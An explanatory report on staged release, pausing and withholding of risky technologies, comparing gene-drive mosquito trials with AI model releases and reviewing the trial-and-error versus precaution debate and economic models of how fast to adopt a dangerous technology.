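# Staged release and halting of high-risk AI and biotechnology

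## Release, staging, pausing and withholding: the choices and the terms

Staged release introduces a technology in steps of growing scale, access or capability, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or stop. A halt stops the development, testing or use of a technology, either because its developers choose to or because a government orders it. Biologists who engineer mosquitoes to suppress malaria use both methods to manage effects that nobody can fully predict, and so do companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models able to find flaws in software or assist with laboratory biology. Both fields usually run a small trial to find out whether a product is safe, but a small trial is itself hazardous for products that may be impossible to withdraw afterwards.

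### Two pairs of releases

In July 2019 Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, released nearly 15,000 male mosquitoes in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso. About 6,400 carried an added gene that damages the X chromosome in sperm, so that the eggs they fertilise never develop. Yao, Millogo and colleagues (2022), in *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*, caught no modified male after the eleventh day. Over the next seven months they tested 1,090 mosquitoes from the area and found the added gene in none. That is a small sample for a village whose mosquito population can pass 100,000 in the rainy season, and the stronger reason to think the gene did not persist is that sterile males leave no offspring to carry it.

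An ordinary gene has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of them, sometimes nearly all, according to GeneConvene's *How will mosquitoes with gene drive be tested?*, so it can spread through a wild population even when it lowers fitness. No one has released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa, and in April 2026 the research was still confined to contained laboratories, according to Target Malaria's *Inside the science* (2026). The belief that nobody could take a gene drive back is therefore a prediction from its design. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) makes the milder claim that unforeseen effects of gene-drive mosquitoes "would be more difficult to reverse", whereas a programme can readily halt releases of mosquitoes whose modification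 dies out.

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was removing access for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

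If a model has open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 with open weights, then deleted it within hours because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and reposted it elsewhere. Microsoft had no way to remove those copies.

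### Recall and the scale of an error

Recall means taking back something already released. Anthropic could recall its models, but Microsoft could not. Even a successful recall only ends new use and does not undo a break-in already carried out with a model's help. Recall also depends on the weights staying secret. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

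Error scale is how much harm one error can do, and whether a smaller trial would reduce that harm. The size of the trial limits the harm from a local error. If something had been wrong with the sterile males in Bana, releasing 60 of them instead of 6,000 would have cut the damage roughly in proportion. A spreading error can reach full scale from a trial of any size, as when a gene drive spreads through mating or people copy open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how copying can also multiply harm. Few people can strip the safeguards from a large model, but a professional team can do so and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run.

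These categories do not match the four technologies perfectly. Some gene drives spread only if the released insects exceed a certain share of the local population, which WHO calls the threshold, and a trial well below that share should produce only a local error. Open weights for a weak model can spread everywhere and do little damage. A hosted model with very few users could start a spreading error if one of them used it to write self-copying malicious software, because switching off the model would not stop the software. The categories should therefore be applied to each error rather than to the technology, and a single release can carry both kinds.

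### Four choices

A developer with a finished product can release it to everyone, release it in stages, pause, or withhold it. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, tie three of these options to the assessed risk of an open-weight model. They recommend full release where the risk is broadly acceptable, restricted or staged release where it is tolerable only with safeguards, and suspension where the model crosses a "red line", an outcome they treat as unacceptable. A red line resembles what AI companies call a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must put specified safeguards in place before continuing.

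A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. A moratorium is a pause that a whole field agrees to or has imposed on it. Either is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. A pause stops learning by doing, in which information comes from scaling a technology up, so the improvement has to come from learning by waiting, in which information arrives over time while the scale stays fixed.

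Withholding has no end date, but it is seldom complete. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and kept it from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. At the same time, it gave the model to about 50 industry partners so they could strengthen their defences, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Releasing a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to vetted users is called trusted access. Anthropic was therefore withholding the model from the public while starting a release with its partners.

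How long withholding works also depends on rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so a company that withholds a dangerous capability may delay its spread by only months. Defenders can use that time. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats how long only defenders have a model as a deliberate choice. In his analysis, immediate release, staged access and withholding can each be the best option, and the case for a shorter period is stronger when wide availability is more valuable.

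### What can be staged

The most familiar way to stage a release is by the number of users or organisms. In what is called a canary release, software engineers gradually expose more users to a new version and return to the older one if preset warning signs appear. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies this method to AI agents, with leaked data and abnormal tool use among the triggers for going back. Setting the triggers beforehand matters because a team that has just launched a product has reasons to explain away a bad sign.

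Location matters more in staging biological releases than AI releases. GeneConvene sets out four phases: (1) laboratory studies and small indoor cages, (2) large outdoor cages or isolated sites, (3) open trials where the disease is present, and (4) monitoring of routine use. Releases can also be limited in time. Mosquitoes whose modification dies out protect people only while releases continue, so a programme can stop by releasing no more. An AI developer can offer a time-limited preview.

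A developer can also release a product's capabilities in stages. Transmission Zero, a mosquito project at Imperial College London, plans to test an antimalarial modification alone and add the gene drive only if that modification proves safe and effective. Field trials could begin at the start of 2027, according to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*. A developer can divide capabilities more finely by restricting individual functions. Anthropic gave Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos, safeguards meant to block most hacking work while leaving the rest of the model open.

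The last dimension is the kind of access: a chat window, a programming interface (API) through which other software can call the model, or the weights themselves. Somewhere along this range the developer loses operational control, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this loss as the reason every check before an open-weight release matters more. Practical access can be narrower than formal release because, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out, weights are useful only to people with the computing power to run them. This is a real barrier for very large models, but it falls as hardware improves, and the developer can't control when that happens.

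These dimensions give unequal protection. Using fewer organisms or a smaller site limits a local error but may do nothing to contain one that spreads. Leaving out the gene drive, or keeping a model's weights private, removes one route by which an error could spread. Researchers on modified mosquitoes have broadly agreed that field tests should begin with sterile or otherwise self-limiting males, and that tests of gene drives should begin under physical confinement. Both rules follow this logic and appear in *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes*. Staging becomes harder once a gene drive leaves confinement. GeneConvene concedes that, for a drive expected to persist, the separate phases may be better understood as "a continuum of expanding releases".

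### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In AI, "staged release" once meant publishing models of increasing size. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that it released in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI could not recall weights it had already published, so what it learned from a small version could change only its decision about the larger ones.

Staged release now usually means gradually widening access to a hosted model. In late June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and in July it opened them to the public, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). The developer can reverse a step in this kind of release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes gradual release of access, where the developer can update or shut down every copy, from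 staged release of weights, where the developer hosts the model for a period before publishing the weights.

Some releases start with restricted access and end with open weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that the company first gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API, and finally published the weights. Z.AI could withdraw access at any stage before it published the weights.

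### Who decides

Funders decide which projects exist. The Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, for example, provide Target Malaria's core funding. The developer then decides whether to ask for a release. For engineered organisms, a national regulator must agree. Burkina Faso's National Biosafety Agency authorised the Bana release in August 2018, eleven months before it happened. GeneConvene adds a further condition, the consent of the communities that host each trial. Authorities can also halt a project after approving it. The online magazine Think Global Health reports that national authorities ordered Target Malaria to suspend its activities in August 2025, after a small release of other modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, although the project had obtained biosafety, environmental and community approvals.

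International bodies mostly advise, as WHO does by publishing guidance. There is also a treaty on the safe handling, transport and use of modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol, to which 173 states and the European Union are parties. National consent protects poorly against a mistake that spreads, because a modified mosquito can cross into a country that never agreed to the trial.

AI companies have had more freedom to decide for themselves, but the US government became more involved in 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show powerful new models to the government for up to 30 days before wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which models the arrangement covers, so outsiders cannot check it. The order to Anthropic, by contrast, was compulsory. OpenAI's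 limited preview of GPT-5.6 was somewhere between the two. The company agreed to it at the government's request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). European rules regulate release decisions more lightly, requiring companies to explain why they are going ahead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes.

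### Missed dangers and false alarms

Whoever decides can make two mistakes. They can release something they should have held, which is a missed danger, or hold something they should have released, which is a false alarm.

Delaying a useful technology because of a false alarm can also lead to deaths. Santhosh (2026), in *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*, reported a WHO count of 634,000 malaria deaths in 2025, about 6,000 more than the year before. The toll of delaying a new tool is the share of those deaths that it would have prevented. Suppose a gene-drive mosquito had a one-in-four chance of working and would cut deaths by 10% if it did. A year of needless delay would then lead to about 16,000 additional deaths in expectation (634,000 × 0.10 × 0.25). Both assumptions are invented for the example, and a fuller calculation would subtract any harm from the drive,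 but even modest hopes for the technology give a result far from zero. WHO asks decision-makers to weigh the risks of a trial against those of the status quo, including continued disease and exposure to insecticides.

The harm from withholding an AI model is often that software flaws go unrepaired. Anthropic objected to the June order, arguing that the ability in question was available in other companies' models and "used every day by the defenders who keep systems safe". Anthropic had an interest in saying this because its product was offline. Still, attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws, and keeping it from defenders helps only if attackers have nothing as good. Trusted access reduces the harm for the organisations on the list, but all others still have to wait for the tool.

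A false alarm is also harder to notice than a missed danger. Investigators can often trace the harm from a missed danger, but nobody can identify the people a withheld product would have saved, and a product that stays in the laboratory yields no field data to show that the alarm was false. If any harm would stay local, a small trial helps with both problems because it exposes few people and supplies the missing data. If the harm could spread, even a small trial may cause it, so the decision has to rest on contained tests, modelling and what can be learned by waiting.

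## Learning from small errors or preventing large ones: the argument

In the 1970s and 1980s, political scientists, economists and philosophers argued over how a society should handle technologies whose dangers nobody fully understands. Their usual examples were nuclear power and synthetic chemicals. Some wanted people to try new technologies and correct their mistakes, while others wanted developers to solve the problems before anyone used the product. Each side was right about some errors, and the same disagreement now applies to gene drives and powerful AI models.

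### Finding safety by trial

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the best-known defence of trial and error. He set out its core argument in April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error* that people learn nothing without error, in reply to critics who thought the accident showed that engineers had done too little to remove risk. First models are unreliable, users find the faults, and later models correct them. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a rule that demanded a guarantee against error.

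Wildavsky expanded the argument into a 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, in which he tried to explain why taking risks makes life safer and why avoiding change is itself dangerous. In the review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist Short (1990) traced the case to three premises. The first is that nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do. The second is that the same objects and actions carry both harm and safety, so banning them to prevent the harm also removes the safety they provide. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a system as a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail.

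If these premises hold, forbidding a trial leaves people with the dangers they already have and may add new ones. In one of Wildavsky's examples, given on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers replace it with something much less familiar. Wildavsky therefore wanted to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by whether it does any harm.

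Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, from resilience, which means recovering from harms after they occur and learning from them. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky explained why anticipation so often fails. A planner has to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs resources that suit many kinds of problem, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought society should rely more on resilience.

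The history of pesticides supports this view. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States dealt with five kinds of hazard, and found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had believed possible. After farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Entomologists netted a tree with its bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchardists quickly did so.

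Other lessons took much longer to learn. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. By the 1920s, some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic. These errors did a great deal of damage before people corrected them, but society could survive the damage and learn from it.

That condition matters throughout Wildavsky's argument. The bees under the net could die without harming the next orchard. A part's failure can benefit the whole only if it stops at that part. Wildavsky recognised this for backup systems, which he said protect people only if they fail independently of one another. Open weights and gene drives designed to spread do not meet the condition.

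Short accepted that people must take some early risks to gain long-term safety, but he thought Wildavsky claimed too much. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society gets safer even as new hazards arrive, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments more active than Wildavsky wanted had done much of the monitoring that improved public health. Wildavsky's inference also has a statistical weakness, because a long record of improvement is good evidence about the typical innovation but little evidence about one that could do more damage than all earlier innovations combined.

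Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society without asking who receives each. The people hurt by an error are often not the people who gain from the trial.

### Errors that leave no second chance

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if they think their institutions or surroundings are so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. The article was about politics, but it describes what this report calls a spreading error.

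Wildavsky's 1979 letter offers a more practical version of the concession. He would guard only against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He would also want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can respond when one fails. The concession does not settle how regulators should recognise a large-scale harm before it happens, which is usually the hard part with a new technology.

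Wildavsky's opponents reasoned from the worst case. He used the phrase "trial without error" for the economist David Pearce's position that technologies should stay out of use until someone had solved the problems they would create. The philosopher Robert Goodin, who opposed nuclear power, also rejected trial and error where a mistake could be too large to correct. Wildavsky answered that people who must know every outcome in advance can do nothing new. To prove that no harm will occur, a developer has to rule out an endless list of hypothetical harms.

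Wildavsky's answer works well against a rule that covers every technology. The Delaney Clause in American food law comes close to such a blanket rule for food additives, because it forbids adding any cancer-causing substance to food, however small the amount or large the benefit. Morone and Woodhouse report that the authorities rarely applied it. Chemists could by then detect traces of something questionable in virtually all foods, and manufacturers kept using saccharin and nitrites because of their substantial benefits. Wildavsky's answer is much less persuasive against a rule that covers only the few technologies whose first serious error could be beyond repair.

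Supporters of strict rules often argue that a cancer-causing chemical has no safe dose, usually on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to exposure, starting from zero. Wildavsky and Wildavsky dispute this and argue that many substances do no harm below a certain level. But even if harm is proportional to exposure, that is a poor reason to forbid a small trial. A hundredth of the exposure would do a hundredth of the harm, so the damage from an error would be limited. The case for a ban would be far stronger if even a tiny dose could do all of the harm.

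In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a claim of this stronger kind about a much narrower class of events. His paper *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal one destroys or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

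Bostrom argued that existential disasters offer no opportunity to learn from errors, so a society has to foresee the danger and pay in advance to prevent it, rather than wait to see what happens and then limit the damage. The two world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl reactor accident were terrible, but they were not existential disasters, and humanity survived and learned from them.

This argument is logically hard to dispute, but it is unclear how many technologies it covers, because Bostrom's categories describe how bad an outcome would be and leave open whether a small trial could cause it. The all-out nuclear war he feared would have required the huge arsenals of the Cold War, and nobody could have started one with a single bomb. Before the first atomic test, however, there was some concern that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. If that had been possible, a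 smaller bomb might have been no safer, because the air would have been the fuel. The fear was mistaken, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time because decision-makers can act only on what they know.

Bostrom's list of possible existential disasters includes an engineered pathogen and a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals. A single release of either might be enough to cause such a disaster. But he also described ways to keep an accident from spreading. For hypothetical microscopic robots that copy themselves, he suggested making them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or keeping them in sealed environments. With precautions like these, people could survive some trial and error even with a technology that could end the species.

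Keeping a virus in a sealed laboratory does not stop others from learning how to make it, and nobody can take back a method once it is published. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that was always fatal to unvaccinated mice, and the work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom noted the suspicion that a similar change could make human smallpox deadlier.

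### Protection first, then trial

Morone and Woodhouse tried to keep the benefits of trial and error without accepting its worst results. They began by asking why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from risky civilian technologies after decades of living with them. They attributed this partly to luck and partly to harms that might not have appeared yet, but also to sensible methods that regulators had developed without quite noticing. Trial and error works well, they argued, when people can bear the effects of an error and clear information about it arrives fairly soon. If either condition is missing, regulators should change the circumstances until trial and error becomes tolerable.

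Their procedure has five steps:

1. Protect people from the worst outcome before learning begins. Regulators can ban a technology or limit its use, contain its effects, design systems so that an error does not lead to disaster, or prepare to reduce the damage.
2. Set this protection cautiously, for something worse than the likeliest case, and decide how far those who want to proceed must prove that it is safe.
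3. Test the risks under controlled conditions, starting with the gravest dangers and the most important uncertainties.
4. Monitor experience, and build a system that looks for errors instead of waiting for them to become obvious.
5. Tighten or loosen the original protection as the results come in.

Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice DNA from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the mid-1970s people feared that an altered bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, prohibited six classes of experiment and required all others to be contained, using both physical barriers and organisms that were very unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios, concentrating on *E. coli* K-12, the bacterium most often used for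 this work.

As reassuring results came in, the NIH allowed more experiments under lighter containment, and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Some critics suspected that the agency and the scientists had been biased about the risks. Morone and Woodhouse were not persuaded, but they thought the strategy suited the problem even if the critics were right, because most of the protection would already have been in place if one of the early tests had confirmed a danger.

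Scaling up a technology can weaken its safeguards, as happened with nuclear power. Designers of early reactors judged whether the containment building could withstand the worst accident they thought credible. As reactors grew larger, regulators could no longer count on the building to hold, and after 1966 they relied more on emergency cooling and other systems meant to keep malfunctions from melting the core. Research on how a melting core behaves then almost stopped, because the aim was to prevent melting altogether. A developer who moves from a small trial to a larger one can make the same mistake if the containment was adequate only for the small trial.

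At Three Mile Island, the protections worked well enough that residents within fifty miles received, on average, less than 1% of a year's background radiation. At a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, staff had turned off the cooling unit on a chemical tank, the equipment for burning off escaping gas was under repair, and the spare tank was full. At least 2,000 people died. Both plants were designed with protective systems, so a regulator who relies on such systems has to check that they still work.

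The method has limits that Morone and Woodhouse partly acknowledge. They concede that full containment is usually unattainable. The method also requires someone to suspect the danger in time, and at first nobody suspected that the fluorocarbons in aerosol sprays might damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers had released them for years before scientists warned of the danger, and no laboratory could realistically simulate the whole atmosphere. By then, regulators could do little except fund research and take fairly cheap precautions, such as the American ban on most fluorocarbon aerosols.

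When feedback is slow, Morone and Woodhouse advise trying several alternatives at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. This is sensible when errors stay local, but if they can spread, every additional trial is another chance of disaster, and slow feedback means that more trials will have started before anyone notices an error.

The fifth step also assumes that regulators can tighten protection as well as loosen it, a limit that is especially important for staged release. The NIH could have brought back its restrictions if a later experiment had gone wrong, but a developer whose product cannot be recalled has no such option. For such a product, the last contained stage has to provide enough evidence to justify every later stage.

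### A worked comparison

A small calculation shows how the right choice depends on how large the error could be. Suppose a product would bring 100 units of benefit but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm in full use. The developer can release the product at once, withhold it, or first run a pilot at 1% of full scale. If there is a flaw, the pilot has a 90% chance of finding it. The delay loses 9.9 units of benefit, a tenth of the 99 that have to wait.

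Immediate release has an expected harm of 50 (0.05 × 1,000), which leaves a net value of 50. Withholding the product is worth 0.

If the error is local, a flaw causes harm of only 10 when the pilot finds it and the full 1,000 when the pilot misses it. The expected harm is 0.05 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000), or 5.45, so staging is worth 100 − 9.9 − 5.45 = 84.65. If any trial can cause the full harm, a flaw causes harm of 1,000 whether or not the pilot finds it. The expected harm returns to 50, the loss from delay is still 9.9, and staging is worth only 40.1.

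| Choice | Net value if full harm is 1,000 | Net value if full harm is 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release at once | 50 | −400 |
| Pilot first, local error | 84.65 | 35.6 |
| Pilot first, spreading error | 40.1 | −409.9 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

For a local error, the pilot is the best choice in both columns. It is better than withholding as long as the full harm is below about 16,500, while immediate release is worthwhile only below 2,000. Wildavsky's argument is strongest here, because a small sacrifice provides the knowledge that prevents a large one. If the full harm is below about 220, however, the harm the pilot prevents is smaller than the benefit lost to its delay, and the developer should release the product immediately.

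For an error that spreads, the pilot is worse than immediate release in both columns by the 9.9 lost to the delay, because it can reveal the flaw only when the harm happens. When the full harm is 10,000, the developer should withhold the product. A developer planning a pilot should therefore ask whether a smaller trial would make the worst error smaller. If it would not, even a pilot that is very likely to detect the flaw has no benefit.

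A contained test of the kind Morone and Woodhouse favour changes the result. Suppose it costs the same, is just as likely to find the flaw, and lets nothing escape. A spreading error then does harm only if the test misses it. At a full harm of 10,000, the net value rises from −409.9 to 40.1. But if the flaw escaped containment in one test out of ten, the value would fall to −4.9, and withholding would again be slightly better. The contained test is worth having only if the containment is reliable and the laboratory is enough like the outside world for the flaw to appear.

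The calculation counts the full benefit of the product under staging even when the pilot finds a flaw and the developer stops. Stopping happens 4.5% of the time and loses 99% of the benefit, so correcting for it would subtract about 4.5 from each pilot figure without changing the order of the choices. The calculation also assumes that a flawed product still delivers its benefit, and that every error either stays fully local or spreads fully. It allows only one pilot and one decision, whereas economists' models let a developer choose the pace of growth. The 90% chance of detection is too high for a rare flaw, which a small pilot may never encounter.

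Setting the value of withholding at 0 also implicitly assumes that the world without the product would stay the same, when existing losses may be growing and a competitor may release something similar anyway.

The figures are also averages over good and bad outcomes, so a 5% chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 500. Wildavsky would have approved, because he argued that anyone who assesses a risk has already weighed how bad each outcome is by how likely it is, so adding "Let's be conservative" at the end counts the danger twice. His objection is fair when the estimates are good, but some extra caution may be reasonable when nobody knows whether the chance of a flaw is 5% or 0.5%.

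For the disasters that worried Bostrom, the probability estimate matters even more. If the full harm were 10 million and the benefit still 100, immediate release would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were below one in 100,000. Sceptics can use such figures to block almost any technology by imagining a large enough disaster, and enthusiasts can use them to approve almost anything by calling the chance negligible.

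## Economic models of how fast to scale up a risky technology

Since 2023, economists have extended models of the choice between a pilot and immediate release to let a developer or regulator change pace as evidence comes in. Most have AI in mind, although little in their mathematics is specific to it. Their advice ranges from decades of delay to full release on the first day, mainly because they assume different things about learning. Most also assume that a small launch can do only a little harm, and much of their advice changes without that assumption.

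### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) concluded in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. With probability p, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at a random time at an average rate of λ a year. When it does, each sector that has switched has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The stuck sectors then suffer damage each year equal to d times their output from the new technology.

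Nobody has to use the technology to learn about the danger. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so p falls with time alone. A sector should switch as soon as

N − O > p × λ × η × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − G)]

Here O and N are the sector's current output with the old and the new technology, g and G are their growth rates, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, p × λ × η is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't return to the old technology. The bracket is what the sector then loses from that point on, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The condition applies when damage is at least as large as output.

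Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is going to happen, and damage of one to five times output. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

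A better technology can take longer to adopt because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities. With a discount rate r of 4%, raising the growth rate G from 2.6% to 3.8% multiplies the present value of the excess damage by seven, because r − G shrinks from 1.4% to 0.2%. With the same numbers, the first sectors meet the condition for switching after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors then wait much longer. This delay depends heavily on the growth rate being close to the discount rate and on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

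In this model, private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

Starting with the safest sectors limits the damage only because a disaster does not hurt sectors that have yet to adopt the technology. If use in one sector could harm the whole economy, the expected damage would be the same whether one sector adopted it or all of them did, while the gains would still grow with each sector that adopted it. Society should then keep the technology out of every sector until p is low enough, and afterwards adopt it everywhere at once. That plan works only if people can learn about the danger while nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption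 about learning by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, which is a weaker claim than that they can do so without any adoption.

### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans made the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In his model, a planner releases AI to a share x of users in a first period and decides in a second period whether to continue. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability p, a larger harm d. Partial use brings a proportional share of both. If the AI is harmful, the planner has a chance x of discovering this before the second period.

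A planner who could not learn would release the AI only if p were below b/d. If the planner can learn and can also withdraw the product, full release is worthwhile whenever

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0, which means p < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of carrying on if the AI proves safe. If it proves harmful, the planner stops and the second period is worth zero. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Learning then raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25% to about 39%. Between those figures, the planner expects the first period to do more harm than good and should release the AI anyway to find out.

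In this model, a small pilot is a poor compromise because it has a downside but cannot change the planner's decision. If p is 30%, the planner would continue after a pilot with no sign of harm only if the pilot had reached at least 22% of users.

If users cannot give the AI up again, caution returns. The best first-period share is then 1/2 + (b − pd)/(2δp(d − b)), as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the planner would expand after a clean first period. With the same numbers and p at 25%, the planner should start with half the users, and full release is best only if p is below about 15%. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints two of these formulas differently, but the versions given here follow from its own objective.)

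The argument for early release fails if even the smallest release does the full harm in both periods, because discovering the harm then comes too late to avoid any of it. In the example, the highest acceptable probability of harm falls from 39% to 25%, the same as for a planner who could not learn.

Guerreiro and two co-authors also have society learn from use, but they find more room for small trials. In their model, the chance of learning about a danger from n test users is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that would reveal it with certainty and α is less than 1. The first few testers are therefore the most informative. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would release a product to everyone at once if

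(N + χ) × σ² ≤ u

where u is the net benefit to one user, σ² is the harm that one user is expected to do to each other person, N is the population and χ is the developer's own exposure. If the harm is larger than this, the regulator should require a test on

n = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), 1}

people. Λ is the expected later gain per user from making an informed decision, divided by the net cost of adding one tester now. Take a country of 10 million people in which 100,000 testers would settle the matter, with α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.01. The best test has 25,000 people and a 50% chance of producing the information.

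*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the first version of the paper, found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and recommended combining tests with liability for harm. In the 2026 version, liability works badly because developers are more optimistic than the public and so underestimate what they will owe. A tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. The 2026 version instead recommends a two-stage decision, in which the regulator first permits full release or caps the size of the test, and later approves or withdraws the product.

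In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, some testing is always worthwhile when the expected harm is too high for immediate release, because the regulator learns a lot from the first few testers and they add little expected harm. The model allows for catastrophic harm but multiplies it by the number of users, so every error is local. If a single tester could start an error that spreads, even a small test would no longer be low-risk. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse, but in that case the regulator can only permit the product or forbid it, with no staged option.

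### Limits for a developer who knows more than the regulator

Each of these models requires the regulator to know how evidence about the danger will arrive. In practice, a laboratory may learn a great deal in private, or nothing, and the regulator may be unable to tell which. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for rules that work tolerably well in either case, judging each rule by its result under the pattern of learning that is worst for the regulator. In its model, the developer learns by doing more research, which cannot be undone.

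Their main theorem is that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. The developer pays a single fee to take part, may then experiment freely up to a level L, and may not go beyond it. The regulator sets L to maximise

[U(L) − U(0)] + V(L)

where U and V are the expected payoffs of the developer and the regulator, given what both believe at the outset. The fee is U(L) − U(0), the developer's entire expected gain. The developer still takes part, because anything it learns along the way can only improve its prospects.

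If further experiments are untaxed, the developer will stop when bad news makes it worried enough. By assumption, the developer always wants at least as much research as the regulator does, so the regulator would want to stop at that point too. A tax on each experiment could make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue.

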